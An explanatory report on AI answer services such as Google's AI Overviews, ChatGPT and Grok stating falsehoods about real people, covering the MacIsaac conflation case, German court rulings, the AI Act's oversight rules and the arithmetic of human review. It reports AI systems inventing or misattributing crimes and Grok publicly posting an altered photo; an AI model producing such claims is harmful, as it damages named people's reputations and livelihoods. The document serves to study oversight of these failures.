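# Human Oversight of Generative AI Answers in Consumer Information Services

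## How do AI services come to state falsehoods about real people?

An answer service is a consumer product that writes text in reply to an individual query. Examples include search summaries and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The best-known search summary is Google's AI Overview, which appears above the ordinary search results and had more than a billion users by early 2025, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). These services usually write a new answer for each query, and usually nobody reads it before the user does. Some answers attribute crimes to real people who never committed them.

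Human oversight here means people check what the software writes and can stop or correct it. Where they could step in depends on how the software produces an answer.

### How the software writes an answer

These services use a large language model, a program that predicts the next word, or more precisely the next fragment of a word, in a text. During training, developers run enormous quantities of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the fragment that comes next. When a user asks something, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again until the answer is complete.

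The model does not look up facts at any point in this loop. For a head of state, whose life thousands of pages describe in similar terms, the most likely continuation is usually also true. For a small-town solicitor mentioned three times on the web, the model will still complete a sentence that begins "She lost her licence in 2014 for" with likely words, but the result may be false. People in the field call such inventions hallucinations. Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, dislike the word because it suggests a program that misperceives the world. They prefer the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", which refers to statements made without concern for their truth.

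The software usually picks from the more likely fragments with some randomness, so the same question can produce different wording, and sometimes a different claim, each time. Personalisation adds to the variation. As Krueger and Osler point out, two users who type identical prompts can get different replies, and the companies intend this. ChatGPT and Gemini both have memory features that adapt answers to a user's earlier conversations. AI Overviews also change, and Google spokesperson Wendy Manton called them "dynamic and frequently changing" in a statement quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*.

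Many services add retrieval, which means fetching web pages or documents for the model to draw on while it writes. Google describes the steps in its guidance for website owners. The model turns the user's question into several related searches. A question about a lawn full of weeds might become searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Google's ordinary ranking systems then find pages for each search, and the model writes an answer from those pages, with links beside it.

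Retrieval gives the model better material, but the model still writes the answer, and the page linked beside a sentence may not support it. Google says that AI Overviews show only information supported by high-quality web results, and so generally do not hallucinate as other systems might. In the same document, Google concedes that AI Overviews can misinterpret a page or miss its context.

### Four ways to a false accusation

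The simplest kind of error is invention. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely claimed that a 2018 *Washington Post* article had reported that the American legal scholar Jonathan Turley groped law students on a trip to Alaska. According to Krueger and Osler, Turley had never travelled to Alaska with students, nobody had ever accused him of sexual harassment, and the article did not exist. The same year ChatGPT gave a journalist a false accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI and lost (Cleary Gottlieb, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output*, 2025).

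Retrieval has not solved this problem, if the plaintiffs in two complaints against Google are right. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that AI Overviews described a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* summarises the company's complaint, which alleges that none of the pages Google linked reported such a suit. In *Murray v. Alphabet*, the subject of Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again*, a Utah man alleges that accusations of sex crimes appeared in the AI Overview and nowhere else. All of these would be fabricated claims in the strict sense, meaning factual statements that the system produced and that no source supports.

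A system can also conflate two people or companies, attaching true facts about one to the other, often when their names are similar. This can do a lot of damage in a few days, as shown by the case of Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, who has won a Juno, Canada's main music award.

MacIsaac was due to play on 19 December 2025 for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. The council cancelled the concert after community members looked him up, read an AI Overview and complained. MacIsaac learned of the summary when the First Nation confronted him with it. By his account in The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), it listed him as convicted of sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, and as being on the national sex offender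 registry. His later court filing gives a slightly different list of convictions, which includes luring a child and assault causing bodily harm. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) adds from the filing that the registration was supposedly to last 20 years.

According to MacIsaac, the convictions belonged to a man in Newfoundland with the same surname. Google never published which pages its system had retrieved, although its spokesperson spoke in general terms of features that "misinterpret web content or miss some context". The First Nation accepted MacIsaac's explanation and apologised publicly. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation* reprints the apology, in which the council attributed its decision to incorrect information from "an AI-assisted search". MacIsaac played elsewhere in Nova Scotia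 that week and later described being afraid for his safety as he walked on stage.

In February 2026 Ashley MacIsaac filed a claim against Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for at least $1.5 million. He argued that Google was liable as the creator and operator of a defective product, and that it should not owe less because software had made the statements. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* quotes the filing's complaint that Google never contacted him, apologised or made a full retraction. In December, however, he had told The Canadian Press that Google had apologised, and no court resolved the discrepancy. MacIsaac ended the suit on 29 July 2026 by filing a notice of discontinuance, as Ridder reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* for the broadcaster Global News. Ridder's fuller report, *Nova Scotia musician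 Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026), notes that such notices do not give reasons and that neither side would explain.

Conflation is hard to catch because the facts being combined can each be true. A reader who followed a link from such a summary might well find a real news report of real convictions. The mistake is attributing one MacIsaac's convictions to the other, and readers have to know that there are two of them to notice it.

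A third kind of false claim draws on a real document about the right person but goes beyond its contents. Sergii Grybniak alleges this in two lawsuits, one against Google over its AI's answers and one against the social network X over answers from its chatbot, Grok. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a sale of crypto tokens raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment sales, accused Grybniak of fraud and of failing to register the sale. A federal court ruled for the SEC on registration but declined to rule on fraud without a trial, because the parties genuinely disputed the facts. Grybniak then settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the final judgment imposed a $100,000 penalty.

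Grybniak alleges that AI answers said a federal court had found securities fraud or had held Grybniak legally responsible for deception. Grybniak also alleges that such answers continued after both companies had received notice, meaning a report that a specific output is false or unlawful. The sample answer from Grok clearly departs from the documents, but only by a few words. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, Grok's attribution of the fraud charge to the SEC looks quite true, but the added words "and a federal court ruling" look wrong.

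The settlement included an injunction under two provisions in the antifraud section of the securities statute. Grybniak replies that those provisions require only negligence and do not establish an intent to deceive. Deciding whether "fraud" is a fair shorthand for that outcome requires knowledge of securities law, and a reviewer with a minute per answer would probably not get it right.

In the last of the four, the model accurately repeats what a false page says. A disgruntled customer might publish a post accusing a dentist of insurance fraud. If hardly anything else on the web mentions the dentist, the post may be the best match for a search on the dentist's name, and an accurate summary would repeat the false accusation and link to it. Google calls such thinly covered subjects "data voids" and reports changes that limit AI Overviews on them and keep out misleading or satirical pages.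 National Post mentions a real case in which a web page falsely described a Quebec businessman as a convicted child molester. Google kept the page in its ordinary search results even after he had proved otherwise. An answer service that summarised that page correctly would have repeated the accusation.

### How a private answer spreads

An AI answer is more than a private matter between the service and one user, partly because many people ask the same thing. Anyone thinking of hiring, booking or dating a person may type the same name, and the search engine can guide them to the same words. In a case where a Munich court granted two publishers an injunction against Google, the false overview came up when a user accepted the autocomplete suggestion "scam", according to UTS (2026).

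Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that a service writes every answer afresh, and that one answer in 1,000 about a certain woman contains a false accusation. If 5,000 people ask about her, about five of them will read it. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, or roughly 0.7 per cent. Yet if she asks about herself ten times, she has a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. (If the service stores one answer and shows it to everybody for a while, she will see what the others see, but only if she looks during that time.)

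It is hard for an outsider to find out how many people have read an AI service's false claims about someone. The commentator Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google in Delaware over outputs that accused him of rape, assault and much else, pleaded that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him, a figure that Google's own AI had given in an answer. Google objected that Starbuck could hardly call the system a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on it for this figure. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that the judge let the allegation stand because the court had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour at that stage. The figure is close to worthless as evidence of how many people read the claims, because a model can fabricate a seven-digit number as fluently as it fabricates a criminal record.

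Readers also pass answers on to other people. The community members who read about MacIsaac took it to their council, so one query led to a collective decision. Wolf River Electric says that customers ended their contracts after seeing the false statement about the attorney general, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. A screenshot of an answer can also keep circulating, even if the service never writes those words again.

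Some chatbots can show their output to people other than the user who requested it. Grok, for example, can post publicly on X. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a woman whose photograph Grok altered to show her in a bikini and then posted. More than a hundred people viewed it in three days. That case concerns an image, but a written accusation in a public thread would reach bystanders the same way.

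Once a web page copies an AI answer, other AI systems can take it in through retrieval as soon as the search engine has indexed the page, or more slowly through training. Google states that its search models learn patterns from publicly accessible pages. Reports of a correction can spread in the same way. When the *National Post* tried the searches in May 2026, AI Overviews about MacIsaac were accurate but still put his name next to sex offences. They referred to the errors that Google had since removed, presumably because so many news stories had covered them.

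Krueger and Osler think that AI systems can also spread gossip about people to one another. By gossip they mean evaluative talk about an absent third party that goes beyond common knowledge and usually alleges that the person has broken some norm. They call it "feral" when it passes from one system to another through training data. Gossip spread this way isn't restrained by the sense of plausibility that may make a person doubt a wild story about a colleague. Krueger and Osler give the example of Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* technology reporter who in early 2023 published an unsettling conversation with Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Over the following months, friends and readers sent him screenshots of hostile answers from unrelated systems. An answer from Google's Gemini criticised a "focus on sensationalism", and Meta's Llama 3 produced several paragraphs of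 abuse that ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

The risk they describe is real, but Roose's case is weak evidence that it has already happened. Their argument requires the hostile claims to have originated with AI models, and they infer this from knowing of no people who made the same accusations. A more ordinary explanation fits the facts equally well. The Sydney affair was widely discussed online, and AI researchers think it likely that this discussion entered the training data of later models. A model trained on the story of a reporter and a chatbot that Microsoft then restricted could produce hostile claims about the reporter without ever having processed another chatbot's output.

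### Who sees the answer, and who knows the facts

MacIsaac found out because the people who cancelled on him told him why. If the council had just booked another musician, he would have lost the concert without knowing the reason. Roose found out from readers who recognised his name. Krueger and Osler raise the case of an employer who asks a chatbot about an applicant, gets a damaging reply and moves on to the next candidate without explanation. The applicant is the one person who could immediately say that the reply is false, but usually never sees it.

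Readers usually lack the knowledge to judge an answer, which is why they asked, and the text gives them little help. The hostile replies about Roose often began with correct facts about his career, and a false sentence among true ones reads the same as the rest. Many AI Overviews end with a warning that AI responses may include mistakes, but the warning is the same whether the summary is right or wrong. The band council in Nova Scotia believed what it read, even though it had good reason to be careful before cancelling a well-known performer's benefit concert.

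The company may hear of a false answer only when one of these two people complains, so public disputes come mostly from people with an audience or a business to defend. They provide little evidence of how often the same thing happens to others. The Volokh Conspiracy counted Grybniak's lawsuits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts. MacIsaac told the *National Post* that the bigger question was whether Google had prevented the same thing from happening to "Joe Smith".

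## What makes human oversight of AI answers meaningful?

"Human oversight" covers several different jobs, which writers on automation usually sort by where a person stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle in which a machine takes in a request and acts on it. Someone *in the loop* approves each output before it takes effect. Someone *on the loop* watches the system run and intervenes when something looks wrong. Someone *over the loop* sets the rules and reviews overall performance without handling individual outputs. But usage varies. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) applies "on the loop" to supervisors who study alert counts and trends, which overlaps with working over the loop.

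The false overview about the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac shows how much the choice matters. With a person in the loop, a Google employee would have seen the text before any user did, and would have had to release or block it. With a person on the loop, the overview would have appeared at once. A supervisor might then have noticed complaints, or a sudden run of answers linking a musician's name with sexual offences, and switched off overviews for that name, but only after some people had read the false one.

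Staff working over the loop might have written a rule months earlier, such as one that lets the software attach a conviction to a named person only if the source page matches that person on something besides the name, like age, home town or occupation. Such a rule could protect MacIsaac even if nobody at Google had heard of him, but nobody there would notice if it failed in his case.

### What an overseer needs

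A person can hold any of these positions and still control nothing. For example, an employee who clicks "approve" 900 times a day is in the loop by definition, whether or not they influence the answers. Two sources help define what else oversight requires: the AI Act (the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence) and a philosophical theory of control that came out of the debate over autonomous weapons.

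Article 14 of the Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it enough
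- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

People who review an answer service's output need access to more than the answer. A reviewer of the MacIsaac overview would have needed the pages behind it and some way of telling the two men apart. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes a court case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name and signature. The opposing lawyers could not have discovered this by rereading the filed transcripts. They found out by obtaining an independent transcript, which differed in 39 places, and by contacting the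 transcriber.

The competence a reviewer needs depends on the claim. Most people can tell that two men live in different towns, but the answers about Sergii Grybniak's settlement probably need review by a securities lawyer.

Time may matter most, though Article 14 does not mention it, unless one reads it into the word "effectively". *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence from patent examination, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. With less time, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid, even though the examiners are trained and the work is familiar.

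By contrast, the article explicitly requires that an overseer have the authority to overrule or halt the system. In an answer service, a reviewer should be able to withhold an answer about a named person without first getting a product manager's approval.

Finally, the reviewer's decision has to affect what happens next. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who, by his own account, found fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft still reached the appeal court. The problem is harder for answer services because the software may write a new text for the next user. If a reviewer corrects one answer without also changing a rule, a source or a block on the topic, the accusation can reappear in different words.

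### Tracking and tracing

The philosophical theory places greater demands on the system itself. When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the principle that humans should control lethal decisions had become popular, but policymakers and engineers lacked a detailed account of what it meant. The paper draws on philosophical work about free will to propose two conditions for meaningful human control.

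The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study with physicians, describes this in practical terms as the ability to adjust behaviour to moral or factual input. The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one designer or user with a proper moral understanding of it.

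Engineers can test for tracking by giving an answer service two sets of pages about a convicted man with a common name. In one set, the convicted man's age and home town match those of the man the user asked about, and in the other they differ. If the conviction appears in both answers, the software is not responding to whether the two are the same man, which is what should decide the answer. Having a person approve the answers before release fixes this only if that person can tell whether the pages are about the right man.

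The theory also explains how people can control a system without intervening directly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* emphasises that tracking depends mainly on how closely a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, and less on whether they operate it by hand. An engineer who writes a good identity rule may therefore have more control over what people read about MacIsaac than a reviewer who approves the finished text.

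The tracking condition does not settle whose reasons the system should track when people's reasons conflict. A householder who looks up a builder has a good reason to want a real fraud conviction in the answer, but an honest person who shares the builder's name has a good reason to want it kept away from that name. A rule against mentioning crime at all would satisfy the namesake and leave the householder worse off. Somebody at the company therefore has to decide how to resolve such conflicts, preferably in writing.

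A company can fail the tracing condition even if no employee is careless. The engineers may know that the system mixes up people with similar names, and the complaints staff may know how these mix-ups affect people's lives, but the condition requires someone who knows both.

In a consumer answer service, different people also tend to hold the knowledge, access and authority that an overseer needs. The person an answer describes knows the facts but rarely sees the answer. The company's staff can remove it but have no particular reason to doubt it, and readers cannot change what the next reader sees.

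Companies leave much of the checking to users. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that commercial chatbot providers warn of mistakes and advise users to check the responses. Experiments can test whether users do check, and whether they notice errors when they do.

### Does Article 14 cover answer services?

Article 14 binds only high-risk systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment. It can also qualify because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Answering the public's general questions about people is not on the list, so a search summary that tells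 a concertgoer about a fiddler appears to fall outside Article 14.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as suitable for all kinds of work without consistently excluding high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not change this if the marketing promotes that use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to areas covered by Annex III. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant could therefore be using a high-risk system.

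The draft's passages on elections are less strict than its passage on general-purpose systems, and it is not obvious how to reconcile the two. Under the election passages, the European Commission would count a system as high-risk only if its purpose is to influence votes, not if it could do so incidentally. A chatbot that gives neutral facts about voting procedures and candidates would not be high-risk. Article 14 probably does not cover an ordinary search summary, but it may well cover a chatbot that its maker promotes for hiring as well as for recipes.

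Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, still expects market regulators to use the guidelines as a benchmark.

Under the Commission's draft, whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, and high-risk systems must have human oversight. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a reviewer.

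None of these oversight duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 8 July 2026 the EU postponed them by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

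Even after those dates, Article 14 will fit consumer services awkwardly. It relies on the organisation that uses the system to assign people to oversee it, as a bank might for a credit-scoring tool, but someone who searches for a neighbour's name has no staff to assign.

### The sceptical case

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the oldest objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), arguing that automating an industrial process may enlarge the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her first irony, that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Automation takes over the routine work, so the operator must watch a system that nearly always works and step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way, and people are bad at both. Mitchell and colleagues add that operators lose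 the skills they would need to step in, because they no longer practise them.

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each AI answer and checks 960 in an eight-hour day. If one answer in 100,000 contains a false accusation, the reviewer will see one about every 104 working days. The right decision would therefore be "approve" for about five months at a time. Bainbridge's operators had instruments and alarms, but a false sentence in a fluent answer looks like all the others, so reviewing answers may well be the harder job.

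Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, is more concerned with what oversight does for the institution. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines rules that let governments use algorithms if a person has some oversight of the final decision. If people cannot oversee the algorithm as the rules assume, these policies instead shield it from scrutiny and leave its underlying problems in place.

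Green's argument about government decisions also applies wherever a company cites human review as a reason to trust its answers, even though an answer service makes no official decision about anyone. By saying "our staff review sensitive answers", a company can cut off a needed discussion of whether its software should write about private people's alleged crimes at all.

Another danger is that the person overseeing the system takes the blame for its failures. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them, and found that responsibility can fall on a human who had limited control over what the system did. EPIC contrasts a *moral* crumple zone, which protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

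A contractor who has 30 seconds to check each answer would be an obvious person to blame for errors, but in the lawsuits so far, MacIsaac, Wolf River Electric and Grybniak all sued companies. Readers may be more exposed to blame. The First Nation that cancelled MacIsaac's concert had no control over the AI Overview, yet it apologised publicly for relying on it. The council was partly at fault because it cancelled without checking further, but its members were also the nearest humans in the chain, and the error began in Google's software.

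### Designing and testing the job

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this. Bainbridge, Green and Elish show that a badly designed job fails, and a company could design a better one. Mitchell and colleagues, writing about AI agents that carry out long tasks for users, recommend deliberate friction at important moments and displays that help overseers regain their understanding of the situation. They also want employers to train overseers to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them before their attention fades and give them work that maintains their expertise. These measures would suit answer reviewers too, although Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test whether the full set works.

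Jerry and colleagues have come closer to a working example with software that writes plain-language medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities. Automatic checks compare each text with the medication data and look for contradictions in dose or timing, missing warnings and hard-to-read sentences. A text that fails goes to a human reviewer, who must deal with it before release. Supervisors track how often texts fail and which reviewer corrections recur, then adjust the rules, prompts and thresholds. The design deliberately avoids both approval by automatic scores alone and manual review of every text.

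They report no user study, so nobody yet knows how well the reviewers perform. Medication is also comparatively easy to check, because the correct dose is in a structured record that the software can compare with the text. No such record exists for most people whose names turn up in a search.

The reply argues more convincingly that a company can measure whether its reviewers do any good, though not by counting the errors they report. Naito explains why with a formula. If *V* is the number of outputs, *p* the chance that an output contains an error and *d* the chance that review detects it, the company sees *V* × *p* × *d* errors and misses *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*). For example, if reviewers see 1,000 false accusations a day and catch 80 per cent of them, the company records 800 errors. If the workload then doubles and the catch rate falls to 30 per cent, it records 600 of 2,000, and the system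 appears to have improved.

Hopkins asks organisations to show that reviewers can catch realistic failures under the conditions in which they actually work. The direct way is to slip answers with known false claims into the review queue. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the true detection rate probably lies between 50 and 70 per cent. The planted answers should be rare, since reviewers who expect every second answer to be false will look much harder than they normally do. The false claims should include conflations and small overstatements as well as wild inventions.

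Such a test partly answers Green's objection, provided that the company acts on a bad result. A company that finds a catch rate of 20 per cent and keeps advertising "human review" has done what Green warned about.

### The arithmetic of reading everything

Under Naito's condition, real human review of every Google AI Overview would require *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs in a period, *L* is the time needed to review one output properly, and *C* is the reviewers' total available time.

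Google handles about five trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day. A study of trending queries in the United States found an AI Overview on 13.7 per cent of them. If that share held for all searches, Google would show about 1.9 billion AI Overviews a day. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take 15.6 million hours a day, which is the work of about 2 million people on eight-hour days. To cover weekends, the company would need about 2.7 million employees on five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

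The result is an illustration, not an estimate of Google's real workload, because trending American queries may be quite unlike the rest of the world's searches. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact share of searches that show an overview. The daily shift would still need about 700,000 people if the share were only 5 per cent, and about 7 million if it were 50 per cent.

Thirty seconds is also a low estimate, since it only gives a reviewer time to read a short answer and perhaps glance at a link. Opening the sources and working out which MacIsaac a court report refers to might take five minutes, which would raise the number of reviewers needed from 2 million to nearly 20 million. Users would also have to wait for an answer that normally appears within seconds.

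Many people ask the same question, so one approval could cover thousands of views if the service stored the approved text and showed it unchanged. Even if nine in ten answers were such repeats, reviewing the rest at 30 seconds per answer would occupy about 200,000 reviewers. Personalised answers, and answers that change as new pages appear, would need fresh approval.

A more plausible workforce of 10,000 reviewers, spending 30 seconds on each answer, could read 9.6 million answers a day, about 0.5 per cent of the total. To cover every answer, they would have to judge each one in 0.15 seconds.

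Hiring does not keep up with growth for long either. In Naito's theoretical model, if the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling a fixed workforce postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito built the model for patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot easily control how much people submit. A search company, by contrast, can lower *V* whenever it likes, because it decides which queries get an AI answer and which get ordinary links.

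A service that shows anything like the current number of AI answers cannot have a person approve each one. People can still read selected answers before release, write the rules that the software applies to every answer, check samples afterwards and correct falsehoods that others report.

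## Does the law require companies to check their AI's claims about people?

Article 14 of the AI Act probably does not cover ordinary search summaries, so people who want a company to withdraw a false answer have relied on older law. In the United States they sue for defamation, and in Germany they invoke the personality right, which protects a person's reputation and, more narrowly, a company's. Neither was made for AI answers, so judges have had to work out how much a company must check what its software says about people. A Munich judgment of May 2026 addresses that question in unusual detail.

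### The Munich case

The judgment by LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, concerns a publishing house and its subsidiary. On 20 January 2026, a search for the publisher's name with the autocomplete suggestion *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") produced an AI Overview that began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. Six days later, another search produced a different text that also began with "yes".

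According to the first overview, the publisher kept demanding money from customers who had already paid, failed to unlock digital content they had bought, and often changed its name and web address to avoid being traced. According to the second, it billed people for "Premium Gold" packages based on phone calls that never happened. Both overviews ended with advice on what to do.

Both also linked to a law firm's warning about a different business, which the software had confused with the publisher and its subsidiary. The warning did not mention either company, and no other linked page connected them with that business.

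The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, by letter and by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and referred the lawyers to an online form. They complained again through the form. On 10 February, a search still returned a text with the same main points as the earlier ones. On 24 February, Google emailed to ask for more information.

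Later the overviews changed, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. Google told the court that machine learning had revised the text and that this met any duty to check. The judges disagreed, finding that Google had not compared the overview with its sources even after the complaints.

### Why Google had to answer for the text

German law lets the target of an unlawful statement get a court order against a *Störer* ("disturber"), even one who was not careless. An indirect disturber, who only contributes to the harm, has lighter duties than a direct disturber, who causes it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, gave ordinary search engines the lighter duties because they usually have no contact with the people who wrote the pages they list and cannot investigate the claims on those pages. They have to act only once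 a specific complaint alerts them to a violation that is obvious at first glance. Google asked for the same treatment and said that the publishers' complaint had revealed no obvious violation.

The Munich judges refused because they considered the overview to be Google's own statement. The software had worded and arranged the answer itself, from the opening "yes" to the closing advice. Most importantly, the answer contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google was responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary enough but the theory of liability unusual.

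That theory changed what the court could expect Google to check. A search engine usually cannot find out whether a stranger's web page is true. Comparing an overview with the pages behind it is much easier, because Google has both texts and need not contact anyone. The court held that Google could do this, at least through suitable control mechanisms, so software could presumably make the comparison. In this case it would have been simple, because the publishers' names did not appear in the law firm's article.

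The judges considered whether the duty to check should begin only after a complaint. They did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained twice. But they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, since Google could make the comparison without outside help.

The judges also worried that the older rule would leave victims with nobody to sue. The law firm had written nothing about the publishers, so it had nothing to retract. If Google could ignore every falsehood that took some effort to detect, the publishers would have had no remedy against anyone. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists this lack of a remedy as one of the judgment's three grounds, along with the overview's own wording and its unsourced claims.

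Google tried to defend the content with customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and poor service. Because the factual claims were so damaging, the court required Google to show that they were true, and it ruled that reviews by unknown users were not enough. It added that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the claims in any way.

The publishers won only part of their case. The judges rejected their objection to a claim that they worked with a particular debt-collection firm. The judges did not find this claim damaging in itself, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement did not mention it.

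### How far the ruling reaches

The judgment is a preliminary injunction, which a German court can grant based on sworn statements, without full proof. It forbids Google from repeating the listed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 per violation, and awards no damages.

Google told Reuters that it planned to appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*). Other German courts are free to disagree with the judgment because a regional court's ruling binds only the parties.

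The plaintiffs were companies, which left open how a court would treat a private person. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order from a court in Aachen, which dealt with such a case on 24 September 2026. The case involved a doctor who had been a chief physician and professor at a university hospital until June. On 28 August, a colleague told him what came up in a search for his name and the German word for being suspended from work. AI Mode, the part of Google's search that writes longer answers, attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor.

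The doctor wrote to Google that day to explain the mistake. Google replied that it would take no action, and it kept to that position after a lawyer's letter on 15 September. The court followed the Munich reasoning and banned the three texts 27 days after his first complaint.

The Aachen judges reasoned that Google could easily have found that the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That may have been true in this case, but it is a poor general test, because a chatbot may well accept an objection whether or not it is right. A man who really had been convicted of a crime might get that fact removed from the answer by firmly denying it. Comparing the answer with court reports and the doctor's career would be slower but much more reliable.

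Two earlier orders came from Hamburg. In September 2025 the regional court there issued an injunction against xAI, which develops Grok, in favour of the German campaign group Campact. Grok had falsely written on X that tax money helped to fund the group. The court attributed the post to xAI because it appeared on Grok's own account, which the company controlled. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) describes the second order, dated 29 September 2025. An AI Overview had reported harsh customer criticism of a business, Google had ignored the business's complaint, and in court Google could not produce any solid source for the criticism. The judges attributed the overview directly to Google but did not hold it liable for every error. Google's duty to respond arose when the business showed specifically that the claim was false.

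The Hamburg approach to Google is therefore milder than Munich's. In Hamburg, the company must react once the complainant provides proof, whereas in Munich it must make some comparisons itself once it receives a complaint, and may have to prove in court that a damaging claim is true.

### The Berlin perfume case

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached what looks like the opposite result (LG Berlin II, 2026). When users asked Google for "scent twins" of a well-known perfume, AI answers named cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The claimant, which belonged to a perfume group, argued that Google was using its trademarks.

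Under EU trademark law, a company uses a mark only if it actively controls the use and makes the mark part of its own commercial communication. The Berlin judges found that Google did neither. In their view, Google created only the technical conditions for presenting other people's content, and the answer's contents depended on which published information fitted the query. They held that a reasonably attentive user would understand an AI Overview as a new format for search results, and that Google did not have to distance itself from the content.

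This conflicts with the Munich judgment on one point. The Munich court held Google responsible because it controls the algorithms, while the Berlin court held that Google has no decisive influence on what an answer contains. Both are partly right, because Google chooses how its system selects and condenses pages, but nobody at Google chose these perfumes. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, thinks the courts nevertheless agree that if users understand an output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text.

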